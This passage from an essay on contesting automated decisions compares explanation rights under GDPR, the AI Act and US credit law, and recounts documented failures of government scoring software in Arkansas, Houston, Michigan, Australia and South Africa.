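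In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific and accurate reasons. A circular only interprets the law, and the bureau can easily withdraw one, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Withdrawing the 2022 circular would not remove the duty, because the regulation has no exception for complicated models, but it would leave lenders with less warning of how the bureau reads the rule.

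| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | How she can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Software alone decides, with serious effects | Her data, and how the company used them to reach the result | Human intervention; contesting the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk AI system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to a regulator |
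| Britain | No meaningful human involvement, with serious effects | Information about the decision | Human intervention; contesting the decision |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Purpose, logic and outcome, without trade secrets | Opting out, or in some cases an appeal |
| American credit rule | Any refusal of credit | The specific main reasons | Disputing errors in the credit report |

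### Explanations that satisfy the law and help nobody

An operator can comply with any of these rules and still leave the person no better able to show that the operator was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant who learns that she was refused for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio", but cannot check the ratio, find out whether a correction would change the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart distinguishes this from four other obstacles: getting no reason, having evidence but nowhere to submit it, having an appeal without criteria for winning it, and winning an appeal that changes nothing. CK faced another obstacle when the authority would not enforce a final court ruling in her favour.

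Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 19 countries and noted whether the people challenging the system had obtained evidence about how it worked. Among the 120 cases with a result, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to this evidence and one of the 11 in which they had none. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. All four challenges with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

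Stewart warns that the cases are not a fair sample, because lawyers rarely take cases they cannot prove. Stewart also recorded borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalises applicants over 50. People with a strong case are more likely to have such a claim, so some of the link between access and winning comes from the definition. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the 120 cases and always had access. The figures are little help in predicting how an individual with a letter and no lawyer would do.

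The argument does not need the figures, though, as Huang and Grote's example of the clerical error in a mortgage application shows.

A simpler obstacle is that some people do not know their rights. According to PPC Land, research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can insist on a person's involvement if software makes a decision about them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions.

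### Letting people test the system

Stewart's remedy is a right to run the system again with changed inputs, much as Huang and Grote suggest, but worked out in more detail:

1. Within 30 days of a refusal, the person asks for access to a test version of the system.
2. The operator provides the same version of the model that made the decision.
3. She submits up to 50 altered versions of her record and sees the resulting scores, but not the model's workings.
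4. If a change that should not matter shifts the result enough, she has grounds for an appeal.
5. The operator must then justify the difference to an independent adjudicator.

In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer may have a good reason for the difference, but it now has to give one. If the employer had instead given her a counterfactual explanation, it would have chosen which change to tell her about.

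The applicant could enter the true date she moved in and see her score rise from 723 to 817. That result and proof of how long she has lived there would together make a nearly complete case. A test would not help the man with 300,000 euros, because the score ignores his savings.

Operators object that this kind of access would expose trade secrets and help people game the system. Stewart answers that 50 queries are too few to map a model's boundaries, and that American civil rights groups have long tested landlords with matched applicants despite similar fears. This is convincing for large models but fails for the simplest ones. If a secret points table has twelve criteria, each with four alternatives to the applicant's own answer, changing one answer at a time reveals the whole table in 48 queries. A lender with such a table would have to accept that one determined applicant could publish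 it, though this may not be a great loss, given that SCHUFA published its own.

Fifty queries also limit what the person doing the testing can find. They are enough to check several suspicions one by one but, by the estimate of Bilodeau and colleagues, far too few to find effects that depend on many inputs at once. An operator could also cheat by making its system behave well only in test mode. Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests to guard against this, and would leave the testing of systems such as fraud detection to licensed representatives.

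BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, makes more modest demands in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants operators to explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse. It says an explanation should contain enough for people to recognise a breach of the law, including the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. BEUC argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also guide Article 86, because both concern a right to a meaningful explanation. It wants people who find signs of a breach to complain to a regulator, which would investigate.

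That route requires less of the individual than fifty tests do, and it can address problems that no single applicant could detect. But it depends on how fast regulators work. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the Dutch authority did not fine Uber until 2026. PersonalData.io is now preparing a class action to get the drivers compensated.

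## Documented failures and how they came to light

Uber's drivers waited six years for a regulator to act, and Uber is now contesting the fine. Failures of government software have also often taken years to come to light, but lawsuits and official inquiries have documented them more fully. Five cases concern home care in Arkansas, teachers' scores in Houston, fraud findings in Michigan, welfare debts in Australia and a relief grant in South Africa. The records generally show what the software calculated, what people learned about it, what the operator knew, who found the fault and who bore the consequences.

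These cases cannot show how often such systems fail, because courts and inquiries look into systems that people have complained about. All five operators are also public bodies, which usually owe people a hearing and have to answer for their decisions in court. A lender that made similar mistakes might never have to explain them in public.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help poor people with disabilities to wash, eat and get out of bed, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Until 2013, a state nurse asked each applicant about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to give, according to *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers later sued the state. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280. From January 2016, the nurse still asked the questions, but a program sorted each person into one of 23 groups and set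 the hours.

Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours of care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that new assessments in February 2016 would have cut the care of Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, from 46 hours a week to 35. A man named Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and whose parents look after him, would have gone from 56 hours to 32. Appeals within the agency put both cuts on hold. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, describes other recipients who lay in their own waste or got bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

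The state said that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the new method was "much more objective". Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of favouritism. Officials also said that many people had gained hours, but according to the recipients the state could not produce figures on gains or losses. Both arguments appear in University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, which reprints part of a magazine article.

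Jacobs sued over what the state had told her. In November 2016, after a three-day trial, a federal judge ruled that the state's letters did not explain the cuts adequately. He ordered the state to give its reasons in plain language, refer to the method, and be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health.

Even a much better letter would probably not have revealed the most serious fault, because a recipient could have checked every answer the nurse typed in and found nothing wrong. The vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a workshop report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, attributes the problem to a method that did not identify the two conditions and to coding errors in the software.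 The plaintiffs' side discovered this only during the litigation, after carefully examining the code and its documentation.

Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016, but the decision settled only his own hours. Seven people then sued in a state court. In May 2018 the judge barred the method for everyone because the state had not told the public clearly enough what it was changing when it adopted the method, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The judge did not bar it for being inaccurate. The state issued an emergency rule the same week. It could not go back to relying on the nurses' judgment because the federal agency that approves the programme refused to accept "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

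In 2019 the state introduced a different system, which found about 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. Three of those who lost care sued, and a federal appeals court let their case go ahead in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). The law forbids the state to cut care while a timely appeal is pending. The state admitted that it had done this to the three and said it was a mistake. They went without help for two to three months, and the state restored their care after they had sued or their lawyer had called.

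The plaintiffs alleged that the same thing had happened to at least 30 others, whose care resumed only after a lawyer contacted the agency. The ruling does not prove these allegations, because the court had to assume at that stage that they were true. The state later settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to write better notices. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the state had received more than 20 warnings before the lawsuit.

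### A score that teachers could not check

Houston's school district scored teachers with a *value-added model*, which estimates how much better or worse a teacher's pupils did on standardised tests than their earlier results would predict. The district first used the scores to award bonuses and later to penalise teachers with low scores. Teachers who asked how the model worked learned that the method was a vendor's private property.

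The teachers' union sued. The vendor let the union's expert examine the system only under tight restrictions, and the expert reported that it could not be interpreted. As the AI Now Institute notes, this finding helped the union, whose main argument was that teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed that argument to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

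The judge's opinion also described two problems that disclosure would not have fixed. The district did not check the scores it bought, so nobody outside the vendor knew whether they were right. And because the model calculated all the scores together, correcting one teacher's data could change every other teacher's score. A teacher who proved that the records had credited her with the wrong pupils might therefore not get a corrected score soon.

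Nobody established in court how many of Houston's teacher scores were wrong. The lawsuit showed that the district was willing to fire teachers based on scores that neither it nor the teachers could verify, which is a fault even if most of the scores were correct.

### Debts calculated from averages

Michigan and Australia made the same arithmetic mistake. Both paid benefits by the week or fortnight but checked them against income records covering longer periods, and both assumed that people earned the same amount throughout each period.

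Suppose a benefit pays 500 a fortnight, minus half of anything the person earns above 100. A woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She is entitled to 13 × 500 = 6,500. The tax office has only her total for the year, which is 26,000, or 1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income, the benefit would be 50 a fortnight, so the benefits agency concludes she should have received 13 × 50 = 650 and demands the remaining 5,850 back.

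In general, if $b(w)$ is the benefit due to someone who earns $w$, and $C$ the set of fortnights she claimed for, the false debt is

$$\sum_{t\in C}\bigl[b(w_t)-b(\bar w)\bigr],$$

where $w_t$ is what she really earned and $\bar w$ her average over the year. It is zero for someone with steady earnings. But people tend to claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have stopped, so the method was wrong for precisely the people an unemployment office deals with.

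Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS in October 2013. The program spread the pay an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. If a claimant had reported no pay for some of those weeks, the program treated this as fraud. The agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission. The penalty could reach four times the benefit, plus interest.

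The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, reports that an audit found 93 per cent of MiDAS's flags wrong and that the state paid 20 million dollars. The percentage matches the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without staff, of which 20,965 were wrong. It covers only those findings, not everything MiDAS did. The agency also reviewed findings in which staff had taken part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, but people accused of fraud after staff had looked at their cases still had little reason to trust the result.

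The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. Previously, staff who saw a mismatch in a recipient's income records would often ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the welfare department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips that were several years old, and used their average income if they could not.

The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that calculating welfare debts from averaged income did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts for the same reason. The department did not appeal those decisions and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients with the same kind of debt could not learn that it was invalid, and the department kept sending them letters. The government conceded only in November 2019,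 after one recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court. A judge later put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people.

### Bank deposits counted as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who cannot support themselves. It pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. Software searches for each applicant in government databases, such as those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and adds up the money that came into their bank account that month. A total above 624 rand leads to a refusal, whatever the money was for. If the database and bank checks conflict, the bank check decides the outcome.

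Two lawyers writing in Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed woman who collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral and then applies for the grant. The software counts the funeral money as income and rejects her.

She may well know why she was refused. The state's lawyer has said that refused applicants learn the reason, although a lawyer for the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, described online rejections that gave no reason. But knowing the reason would not have helped her, because the regulations did not let people submit new evidence on appeal, so she could not have told anyone about the funeral.

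The government had known about the errors for years. In October 2021, a report by the research unit SALDRU and a team at the Treasury noted that the unemployment data were one to two years old and estimated that the checks falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35 per cent. This estimate predates the 2022 rules. When those rules took effect, the number of approved applicants fell in a single month from 10.9 to 5.6 million, but the government lowered the income limit at the same time, so the fall does not measure errors.

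In January 2025 the High Court found the checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). By then both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Judge Twala ruled that income means regular earnings from work, business or investments, and that applicants must be able to submit new evidence and apply in person. He also concluded that the government used the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million.

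The government disputes this and has appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers argued that no system for millions of people can be perfect and that replacing the software with staff would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, answered that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility rules openly. The court reserved judgment. The government says it cannot finalise its plan for permanent income support before the ruling, allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports.

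Brickhill also told the judges that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This failure rate is not evidence that the first decisions are sound, because an appeal that consults the same records without hearing from the applicant will repeat the same mistakes. The state's lawyer said that applicants can have their records corrected, which would help someone whom a database wrongly lists as employed, but not the woman with the funeral money, whose bank record is accurate.

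### Who held the proof

Only Houston's system was a complex statistical model. Michigan and Australia divided a total by a number of weeks or fortnights, South Africa compared a sum with a limit, and Arkansas sorted people into groups by fixed rules. A clerk could have done most of this with a pencil, so the size of the model does not explain why the errors lasted. It matters more who held the evidence that would have exposed them:

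| Case | What the person received | What would have exposed an error | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | New weekly hours | The code and its documentation | The vendor |
| Houston | A score | The model and the data on all pupils | The vendor and the district |
| Michigan | A fraud finding and a bill | Her pay for each week | Her employer, and perhaps she |
| Australia | A debt | Her pay for each fortnight | Her employer, and perhaps she |
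| South Africa | A refusal | What the deposit was for | She did |

In Arkansas and Houston, people needed someone to inspect the system. In the other three cases, an affected person could have shown the error without seeing the code, if the operator had asked her in time and listened. Publishing the software would have helped campaigners spot the averaging, but it would not have added the funeral money to the file.

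In Michigan and Australia, the software also shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. An agency would normally have to prove an overpayment, but with averaging it could calculate a debt and leave the recipient to disprove it. Sending a demand cost the agency almost nothing, while the recipient might have to find a former employer who had gone out of business. The agency could therefore be wrong very often and still gain money, as long as most people paid or gave up.

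Among the people an error affected, those who had a lawyer or persisted as far as a tribunal got their money or care back, and the operator then knew that its method had failed. The others did not find out about the failure. People in these cases lost because they believed the operator when it was wrong, whereas in formal models of secret rules people lose because they guess wrongly what the operator wants. The Contrarian adds that the poor, the sick and the disabled are the least able to sue. The programmes served these groups, so most of the people harmed by the errors were those with the least chance of exposing them.

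An operator may not understand its own system either. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula it had built itself to calculate the cost of caring for people with severe disabilities, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42 per cent. The state called the formula a trade secret. A lawsuit revealed that the state had discarded most of its data as too flawed and built the formula on the rest. Officials who heard appeals would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to Richard Eppink, the lawyer who brought the case.

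Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose work was behind the Arkansas system, does not think people need to understand the calculation. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said, and he argued that a complex method can allocate care better than a crude one. But anyone can see whether a washing machine has cleaned the clothes, and return it if it has not. Arkansas had no comparable way to tell whether 35 hours would be enough for Ethel Jacobs, except that she and her son said it would not. Fries had advised the state to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, and he called what it did instead "really stupid".

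### What the stored records made possible

The same cases support the claim that software leaves evidence which human judgement does not. Once Australia conceded, it could identify the debts based on averaged income and refund them in bulk, without asking each person to prove anything. It had collected about 750 million Australian dollars on those debts and began repaying it in 2020. Michigan's agency could review more than 20,000 findings and count its mistakes because the software had recorded each finding.

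In Arkansas, one examination of the code showed why hundreds of people had lost hours of care. If a few dozen nurses had each underestimated the needs of people with cerebral palsy, there would have been no single error to find. The state's suspicion that nurses had played favourites was also hard to prove or disprove, because each nurse had used her own judgement.

The records did not prompt anyone to investigate, however. The department held the evidence against Robodebt for years before a court case forced the government to act on it, and Arkansas's errors came out only because a lawsuit gave the plaintiffs access to the code. Refunds came too late for people who had borrowed money or sold things to pay a false debt, and lost hours of care cannot be restored. In the United States, people who wrongly lose Medicaid services generally cannot claim money from the state, which is immune from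 such suits, so the Arkansas lawyers got their settlement by suing the officials personally.

South Africa may face a harder version of this problem if the appeal court upholds the judgment. The state could use its files to list the applicants it refused because of a bank deposit, but it never asked them what the deposits were for. To find out which refusals were wrong, it would have to ask millions of people about their deposits.
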